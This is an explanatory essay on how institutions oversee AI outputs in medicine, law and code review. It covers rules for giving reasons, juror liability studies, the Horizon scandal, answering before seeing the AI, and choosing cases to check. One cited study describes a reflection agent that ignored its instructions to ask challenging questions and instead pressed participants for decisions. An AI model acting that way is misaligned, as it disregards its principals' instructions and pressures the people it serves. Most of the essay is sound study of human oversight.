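Reporting software might let a radiologist accept the AI's finding with one click, but open a comment box if the radiologist changes it. Only radiologists who disagree with the AI would then have to explain themselves, even if nobody at the hospital ever decided that this should be the rule.

The burden of justification is the duty to give reasons. A convention, whether a written policy, a form or a habit, can place it on whoever accepts the AI output, whoever departs from it, or both. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*, a guide for doctors, lists questions that may matter in a malpractice defence. One is whether the clinician overrode the AI, "and why". Another is whether the clinician documented independent reasoning, but the guide has no matching "why" for a clinician who followed the AI.

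The rule about who must give reasons determines whose thinking can be examined later. It also makes either accepting or rejecting the AI's output more work. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Requiring experts to fill in a comment box when they reject an AI's suggestion may therefore lead them to accept more suggestions, even if nobody reads the comments.

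### Four possible rules

The 200 outputs from the earlier worked example can be used to compare how much time each rule takes. Reviewers accepted 12 of the AI's 20 errors, corrected the other 8 and changed 9 right answers to wrong ones, which left 21 wrong final answers. The table is based on the assumptions that each written reason takes two minutes and that the rule doesn't change what reviewers decide.

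| Who must give a reason | Reasons written | Time | Wrong final answers with no reason on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever overrides | 17 | 34 minutes | 12 accepted errors |
| Whoever accepts | 183 | 6.1 hours | 9 bad overrides |
| Both | 200 | 6.7 hours | None |
| Neither | 0 | None | All 21 |

Asking for reasons only when someone overrides the AI takes little effort, which is probably why it is tempting. More than half of the wrong answers came from people who accepted the AI's answer, but the 17 comments cover only overrides. A manager who reads them will find 9 bad overrides and may wrongly conclude that the department's problem is people who don't trust the AI.

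A rule that requires reasons only for accepting the AI's advice has the opposite problem, because it lets reviewers reject good advice without explanation. This can make their decisions worse, as it did for the physicians in the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes. The rule makes sense where a wrong acceptance is especially harmful, such as when an official adopts a recommendation to stop someone's benefits.

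If everyone has to give reasons, every error will in principle be on record. However, most of the reasons will be the same. "The detector is accurate on scans like this one and I saw nothing against it" is a good reason to defer, but reading it repeatedly teaches people little. Reviewers will soon start pasting it in, even for scans they didn't examine.

If neither side has to give reasons, a team can still check outcomes and count errors, but it can't find out why people made them. That may be acceptable for low-stakes work such as sorting routine mail.

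A quicker compromise is to ask for a reason for every override and for a random tenth of acceptances. In the example, that comes to about 35 reasons and a little over an hour. The sample would contain only one or two of the 12 accepted errors, so it wouldn't be useful for catching them, but it would show whether people who accept the AI's output can point to anything they checked.

Under any of these rules, a useful reason names something a colleague can check, such as a bright line on a particular slice of the scan. But an experienced radiologist may correctly notice that an image looks wrong before being able to say how. If radiologists can't enter "looks wrong to me" on the override form, some correct overrides will be lost. Listing it as a category also lets the department measure how often such hunches are right.

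### The case for examining dissenters more closely

A good argument supports the lopsided rule. In the example, 9 of the 17 overrides were wrong (53%), compared with 12 of the 183 acceptances (7%). A reviewer with limited time would find about eight times as many mistakes per case by rereading overrides rather than acceptances.

The argument gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, and reviewers still accept 60% of its errors and reject 5% of its right answers. In 200 cases, they would override the AI about 11 times. About 86% of those overrides would be wrong, compared with about 1% of acceptances, and overrides would account for four-fifths of all wrong final answers.

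Some people expect medicine to reach that point soon, if it hasn't already. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI alone will probably do better on cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI. Two of its authors have a commercial interest in that outcome, since one runs a medical AI company and the other founded a venture capital firm. But the GPT-4 trial also supports the claim, so their interest is not much of a reason to dismiss it.

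The argument leaves out how anyone knows that the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases. Overrides are often the first sign that a system has started to fail. If the comment box halves overrides, a manager who treats them as a rough count of AI errors will think the AI has improved, and will see even more reason to question the people who still object. The argument also gives every mistake equal weight, but an override that guards against a missed bleed can be worth making even if such overrides are usually wrong.

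So it seems reasonable to make dissenters give reasons only if someone has shown how accurate the AI is on this kind of case and keeps checking. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, takes a similar view in a governance framework it published in October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework's central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", and that both authority and oversight can change as performance does. The framework isn't binding, and it concerns AI agents that carry out clinical tasks, but the principle applies equally to a detector whose flags a radiologist must give reasons for rejecting.

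### How jurors judge the radiologist who disagreed

A hospital can choose its own rule, but a jury may later apply a different one. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about one who missed lung cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read either that an AI had also missed the abnormality or that it had found it, and some in each of these groups were also told how often such a system is wrong.

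In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 50.0% did when the AI had also missed it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a figure of about 56% when no AI was involved. Contradicting a correct AI therefore raised the share by about 17 points, while making the same mistake as the AI lowered it by only about 6. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% found against a radiologist who had missed what the AI found, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

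Information about error rates made participants more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong), the proportion who found against the radiologist fell from a half to a third. They may have taken a low error rate as a sign that the bleed was very hard to see. The best detector in the Stockholm comparison had a false omission rate of about 0.5%. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know that it errs. That may explain part of the effect, but it doesn't fit this comparison, in which the radiologist agreed with the AI. If participants had learned only that the AI was fallible, its agreement should have been a worse excuse.

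Error rates also matter because the cases that reach court are not a representative sample. Suppose a detector raises 100 flags and a radiologist dismisses 50 of them, 48 correctly. Only the two wrong dismissals can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. The jury in such a case hears that the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, but doesn't hear about the 48 correct dismissals. Telling jurors what share of the detector's flags are false gives them some idea of how often doctors are right to dismiss one.

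These experiments cover only missed abnormalities. Participants never judged a radiologist who believed a false flag, so that a patient had a needless scan or went without a stroke drug. Doctors who fear being sued for a missed abnormality more than for acting on a false flag have a reason to go along with flags they think are false. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that patients then face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests.

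### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein's group then tested whether a different workflow would help the radiologist. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and its preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

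Of the participants who read the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the double-reading version. The effect is probably real, but with samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

The two versions differ in how often the radiologist looked at the scan and in whether they formed a view before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A second full reading takes time on every scan, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). But noting a first impression before opening the AI's result might take only seconds, and it would also give the department the record of unaided judgements it needs to measure deference.

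The patient was no better off in the double-reading version, because the radiologist was wrong both times and dismissed the same correct flag. Jurors gave credit for a careful process, which is what they must judge under negligence law. But a hospital that adopts double reading for legal protection should still check whether its radiologists catch more bleeds.

### When the AI's advice departs from standard care

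Jurors may also judge a doctor by ordinary medical practice, which an AI's advice can contradict. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts leave the decision to a jury.

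Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. She came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

US laypeople gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. But the doctor who rejected the advice also departed from the standard dose, so the gap reflects both departures. Grouping the US averages by the dose the patient received separates the two effects.

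| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor lost 0.42 points for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received, and 0.29 points for departing from standard care, whatever the AI had advised. These participants therefore gave the AI's advice slightly more weight than standard practice, even though that advice had harmed the patient in the versions where the doctor followed it.

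The German physicians penalised a doctor who gave the non-standard dose against the AI's advice by about 0.75 points. Their penalty for giving the standard dose against its advice was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. German laypeople clearly penalised only the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups found accepting and rejecting non-standard advice equally reasonable. The measured differences were small (0.13 points in the US sample), but their test treats any gap under half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points here, as no difference. By that standard, the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice would also be too small to matter.

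All of these participants read a short summary, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also analysed answers from 2023 and 2024, and people's views of AI have probably changed since then. Real cases can't yet settle the matter. Richard Anderson, who heads the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

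Doctors may still act on the fear of a lawsuit. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable when they overrode their detector. The public seems to want doctors to be able to overrule AI. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of US adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, compared with 9% if no doctor reviewed the decisions. People can want doctors to overrule AI and blame those who do it badly without contradicting themselves, but doctors who expect blame may be more hesitant to overrule it.

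### The proposed liability shield

In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. The policy also covers physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

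Contracts, however, currently tend to shift liability away from AI developers. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that an earlier AMA framework on liability also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party cover another's legal losses.

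The AMA's case is strongest when a doctor couldn't have checked the AI's output. Its example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may have no way to verify the inputs. The vendor or the hospital is better placed to find and fix that kind of error, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for it.

The case for legally protecting doctors who decline AI advice is weaker where the AI was right. If a detector correctly flags a bleed and a radiologist dismisses it without looking properly, the product has no defect, so the vendor owes nothing. If the law also protects the radiologist, the patient may be left with the loss and no one has to explain what happened. Broad protection would then work much like a rule under which neither side gives reasons. The effect would depend on the wording, and lawmakers could keep ordinary negligence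 claims. They could also limit protection to doctors who recorded a checkable reason at the time, whether or not they followed the AI. That would produce some self-protective paperwork, but it would remove much of the legal advantage of simply agreeing with the AI.

### Computer evidence in court

Courts face a similar question when someone disputes a computer's output, and English law has shifted the burden of explanation onto that person. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the requirement was becoming impractical and did little to catch the real causes of error. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a machine was working properly unless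 there was evidence that it wasn't.

At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Many subpostmasters said the software was wrong, and many were told that nobody else had reported such problems.

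The presumption could be rebutted with evidence, but that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, which subpostmasters couldn't see. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. When the Post Office sued him, the judge held in 2007 that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial, lost, and faced a bill for costs of about £321,000. The case was civil and depended partly on his duties as the Post Office's agent, but he faced the same difficulty as the criminal defendants.

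In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions as a group.

A system's high average accuracy is, on its own, weak grounds for presuming that it was right in a particular case, because a court sees only the accounts that someone disputes. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their books monthly, and the software reports a false shortfall in one account out of every 2,000. The software is right 99.95% of the time and still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If 60 subpostmasters also steal that year, half of the people accused are innocent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) To judge how far the software's accuracy supports an accusation, someone has to compare the rate of machine error with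 the rate of the wrongdoing it is supposed to reveal.

Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption for evidence that software generates, rather than records that a device merely stores, such as text messages. The presumption still stood when the call for views closed in April 2025.

AI is about to help decide which documents a defendant sees. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports that the Home Office is funding a pilot of tools that summarise digital material for investigators, with a national rollout planned by 2027. Investigators need such tools because some fraud cases involve more than four million documents. But if a tool overlooks the equivalent of a Horizon error log, the defence may never learn that it had grounds to object. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, warns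 of a culture in which people treat flawed outputs as neutral and beyond challenge.

A proposed US rule would put the burden of giving reasons on the party that relies on the AI. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires anyone who calls an expert witness to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. So a party couldn't avoid questions about an AI's reliability by presenting its output without an expert. The federal judiciary accepted public comments on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule is not in force and couldn't take effect before December 2027, even if it were approved at every remaining step.

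Rule 707 would have drawbacks too. Section 69 also made the party relying on the computer prove that it worked, and the Law Commission had reasons for wanting it repealed. Testing a system properly is expensive, and a small business with accurate records might lose its case because it couldn't afford the tests. One middle course is to accept routine records until the other side gives a specific reason for doubt, and then require whoever controls the system to hand over its error logs and test results. Castleton could at least have given a specific reason for doubt. The same approach applies in a hospital, where a radiologist can explain what looks wrong on the scan, but only the vendor or the hospital can say how often the detector fails on similar scans.

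### Whose objection counts

A rule that requires experts to give reasons for disagreeing with an AI affects junior and senior staff differently. A senior radiologist who writes "clinical judgement" in the comment box will probably not be asked to explain further, but a trainee who writes the same thing may have to defend it to a superior who has already agreed with the AI.

Suppose a trainee disagrees with both a superior and the AI on a yes-or-no question where either answer is equally likely. The AI is right 90% of the time, the superior 85% and the trainee 80%. If all three err independently, the trainee is right in about 7% of such disagreements. But if the superior merely deferred to the AI, their agreement adds no evidence, and the trainee is right about 31% of the time, like the expert in the earlier 90/80 example. Knowing whether the superior reached a view before seeing the AI's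 answer therefore helps in deciding whether to overrule the trainee.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes one way such objections go unheard. In what she calls testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. One of her main examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves a Black defendant despite plain evidence that he is telling the truth. She also discusses a version in which people don't ask for someone's view at all. A hospital comes close to that if its software lets only senior staff record a disagreement.

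A superior who gives trainees' readings somewhat less weight because trainees make more mistakes is responding to evidence. The discount becomes an injustice if prejudice, such as a reaction to an accent or an assumption about what nurses can know, makes it larger than the trainee's record supports. An AI can make this harder to notice, because "the software agrees with me" sounds like an impartial reason. In the Horizon scandal, a Post Office guide for investigators sorted suspects into racial categories using offensive terms, so prejudice may have played a part. But subpostmasters of every background were disbelieved, and trust in the computer would probably have been enough to cause that.

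Research on speaking up, most of which predates today's AI, suggests that people never voice many of their objections. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 airline crew members for *Silence That May Kill* (2012) and found that the crew members had kept quiet in about half of the situations where they thought they should speak. When people do speak, the credit they get depends partly on status. In *Who Gets Credit for Input?* (2015), Taeya Howell and colleagues studied 693 credit union employees and found that, among those who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more recognition to full-time staff and to members of the ethnic majority.

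Two hospital experiments suggest that circumstances strongly affect whether people challenge an expert. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, they used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. Both experiments were small and they differed in other ways, but a junior reviewer who knows the subject and can ask someone else first is probably much better placed to object than one who is alone with a comment box.

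## Setting the order of work and choosing what to check

Reviewers need their own view of a case to compare with the AI's. How often they form one depends partly on two choices a department makes before any case arrives. It decides whether reviewers record their judgement before they see the AI's, and which outputs get a full check. In a full check, the reviewer works out the answer from the scan, the file or the statute, instead of reading the output to see whether it looks plausible. Few departments have time to check every output this way.

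### Answering before the AI does

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues say anchoring is why the pathologists in their study shifted towards the AI's estimates. A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer avoids that anchor but is anchored to their own answer instead. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is right more often.

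Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, a set of methods that interrupt quick judgement during a decision. Doctors already used other forms to reduce diagnostic errors, including checklists and a rule that they must explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such methods would also work with AI. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

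When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 57% respectively. These figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions. The experiment found no evidence that answering first worked better than waiting or clicking.

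In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight entered their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. They changed only 70 of 10,560 entries, or about 5% of the number on which the AI disagreed with them.

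The right answer is most certain for findings on which radiologists normally agree. When the AI was wrong on those findings, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time and the others 62%. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. Taken at face value, answering first raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of such findings. That threshold is imprecise because the groups were small, but this AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings. Order mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. Both groups reported about two-thirds of those the AI had flagged, perhaps because radiologists look hard for life-threatening problems anyway.

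People sometimes abandon their first answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, five specialists who made a diagnosis before consulting the AI then moved strongly towards its view. Six other physicians used it throughout, agreed with it less and were no less accurate. Eleven people are too few to settle much, but the contrast with the veterinary radiologists may be because they saw only a flag and a percentage, whereas this AI was a language model that presented evidence, which gives someone a reason to change their mind. Confidence probably matters too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that among 27 participants, those more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's when it differed, even after adjusting for who was right.

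### What a trial of 70 physicians shows about order

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven could see the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise them after reading its response. Average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI on its own averaged 87%.

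This is good evidence that physicians did better on these cases with the AI than without it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of order. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for answering first to an 8-point advantage for seeing the AI first, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to treatment, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.026).

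The 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers, not the score of a separate group of physicians, so the rise to 82% includes anything they would have gained just by rechecking their answers. The AI was also better than the physicians at these cases, so any order that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order makes physicians better at catching a wrong answer.

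The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answer did not fully prevent this. Many physicians in the AI-second group therefore had their own diagnoses repeated to them when they expected a second opinion, which may partly explain why they scored slightly lower. A department that wants two independent judgements should store the reviewer's answer where the AI can't read it.

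The evidence that reviewers make better decisions by answering before they see the AI's output is weak, and the case for answering first gets weaker as AI becomes more accurate. But answering first has other uses. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and a department can't measure deference well without knowing what its reviewers would have said unaided. A random sample is enough for measurement, so a department could ask for a first answer on one case in ten and let reviewers see the AI's output immediately on the rest.

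### When the first answer becomes a formality

It is uncertain whether experts take longer when they answer before seeing the AI's output. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each image in either order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, cases took 688 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the group meant to answer first hadn't followed the instructions, and excluding them widened the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%. At 1,000 cases a day, an extra 92 seconds per case would add more than 25 hours of work each day.

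Reviewers under that kind of pressure can skip the first reading. Bleeds are so rare that a radiologist who enters "no bleed" before looking at anything will nearly always be right. This habit shows up only in the few positive cases. The on-call radiologists in Stockholm, who had no AI, found 86% of the bleeds. If radiologists in a similar department catch only half of the bleeds in their first answers but nearly all of them in their final reports, they are probably waiting for the AI.

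Making the form longer could make matters worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. People corrected fewer AI errors when they had to take just one extra step, supplying the correct figure after marking one as wrong. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A first answer should therefore take seconds to enter. It might be a diagnosis, a grade or, for a lawyer about to read a draft contract, a line naming the clauses it must contain.

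Holding reviewers responsible for being right, rather than for filling in the box, may also help. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka's group in which participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two other ways to make people think before they accept an output. The first is a reflection machine, which is software that asks the reviewer questions. It might ask a radiologist what on the scan supports the label "benign", what else the nodule could be, or whether the patient is unusual. The second is to show the reviewer defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief that one had grounds for. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025 that decision software should display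 defeaters next to its output. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence behind the output, such as the patient having moved during the scan. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, such as laboratory values that fit another disease. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias.

They accept that reflection machines need time that some decisions don't allow, and that reviewers may learn to click through the questions. As a remedy, they propose follow-up questions that depend on what the reviewer wrote. They worry less that people will defer to the reflection machine itself, because it asks questions and doesn't state facts. That seems too optimistic, since a question like "Have you considered the smoking history?" plainly suggests an answer.

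A reflection machine may also fail to ask the questions its designers wanted. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines an AI agent that guided people's reflections in a randomised trial. The agent's instructions called for gently challenging questions, but it almost never asked any. It did press participants for decisions, and asked again when they hesitated, which produced weaker commitments. The agent wasn't helping anyone review an AI's output, but a hospital that installs a reflection machine runs the same risk. The hospital should read a sample of the questions the machine asks.

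The main danger with defeaters is having too many. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the software produces a defeater for all 1,000. Then 950 of the defeaters will be arguments against correct outputs, and reviewers will either ignore the defeaters or reject good outputs because of them. Defeaters therefore help only if they appear mostly on wrong outputs, and a department that could arrange that would also know which outputs to check in full.

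### Which outputs get a full check

Suppose the department receives those 1,000 outputs every day, each a yes-or-no answer, and has time for 100 full checks. Assume that a full check always catches any error in the output. If reviewers choose the 100 cases at random, they will find about 5 of the 50 errors. To find more, they need a trigger, a rule that picks out cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong.

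One such rule is to check whenever a second model disagrees. Suppose the second model gets 90 of the 1,000 wrong, including 20 of the 50 that the first model gets wrong. Then only the first model is wrong on 30 cases and only the second on 70, so they disagree on 100. Checking those 100 finds 30 of the first model's errors, six times as many as checking 100 at random. The rule misses the other 20 errors, which are among the 900 outputs on which the models agree. Models trained on similar material probably share many errors, so adding a third similar model may not help much.

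Low stated confidence can also trigger a check. Models tend to overstate their confidence, but this matters less here than it does to someone reading a single output, because the department only needs to rank the cases. If the 100 outputs with the lowest stated confidence contain most of the errors, checking those outputs will catch most of the errors even if their stated confidence was 85% and only 70% were right. The trigger fails when stated confidence is just as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

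Unfamiliar cases are worth checking because the AI's record may not apply to them (see Lange's condition about validated domains). Simple rules can catch many of these cases, for example by flagging any patient under 18, any scan from a new machine or any contract under foreign law. These rules miss cases that are unusual in ways nobody thought to list.

High stakes can justify a check even when an error is unlikely. If a wrong drug dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong appointment letter, checking a dose with a 1% chance of being wrong is more worthwhile than checking a letter with a 20% chance, but a department that ranks cases only by the chance of error will check the letter first.

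### Why some checks should go to unflagged cases

The table compares three ways to use the 100 checks. Reviewers can check only flagged cases, check cases at random, or check 80 of the flagged cases, chosen at random, and 20 of the others.

| Daily checks | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 5 | 45 |
| 100 flagged | 30 | 20 |
| 80 flagged, 20 unflagged | 24.4 | 25.6 |

With the split, reviewers find between five and six fewer errors a day, because only 2.2% of unflagged outputs are wrong. The loss is smaller if the trigger also ranks the flagged cases, since reviewers can then skip the 20 least suspicious. But a department that checks only flagged cases will know that it found 30 errors, not whether it missed 2 or 200. Over 30 days with the split, reviewers will check 600 unflagged cases and find about 13 errors. From that, the department can estimate that the trigger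 misses about 20 errors a day, though the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 33.

Checks of unflagged cases also help explain changes in the number of errors found. Suppose reviewers used to find 24 errors a day in the flagged cases and now find 12. The AI may be making half as many errors, or it may be making as many as before while the trigger catches only half as many of them. The flagged cases look the same either way, but reviewers would find about 7 errors in 600 checks of unflagged cases if the AI had improved and about 23 if the trigger had deteriorated. Seeded errors can't replace these checks, because they include only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

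The 20 cases have to be chosen at random. If reviewers pick ones that look odd, they are applying a second trigger, which will have its own blind spots. Reviewers also shouldn't know which of the day's 100 cases the first trigger flagged, or they may look less carefully at the rest.

### The traffic-light trial

Physicians seem to benefit from warnings based on other models' assessments. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by the group behind the Pakistani experiment with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the first trial, one group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each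 recommendation, both based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost because of planted errors in the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and aren't strictly comparable. The group with the traffic light also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so some of the gain may have come from that figure. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was far more likely to be correct than it would be in a clinic. Other models may also spot errors that a researcher wrote more easily than errors that a language model made, because they may be prone to the same errors as that model.

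Averaging the three models' ratings has a drawback too, because it can hide disagreement. Ratings of 95, 95 and 20 average 70, and so do three ratings of 70. The low rating might be a mistake, or it might reflect something the other two models did not detect. A department that sends disagreements for a full check could use the lowest rating, or the spread between ratings, instead of the average.

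### When volume outgrows the reviewers

AI also increases the number of outputs that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for doubling output per engineer with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes. By April 2026, developers were submitting about three times as many as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

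At least one person reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Most of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments, which fell from 39% of changes to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if these reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and approved any further changes without comment.

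Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes. Perhaps the lost reviews had added little, or the AI reviewers caught the same mistakes. But He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses many defects and slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

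Other evidence suggests that this company isn't unusual. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as AI-assisted changes become larger and more numerous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed a smaller share of changes with signs of AI authorship than of other changes; the median gap was 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

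*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans for these clots that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Patients' death rates stayed about the same. According to the paper, the radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the data fit either explanation.

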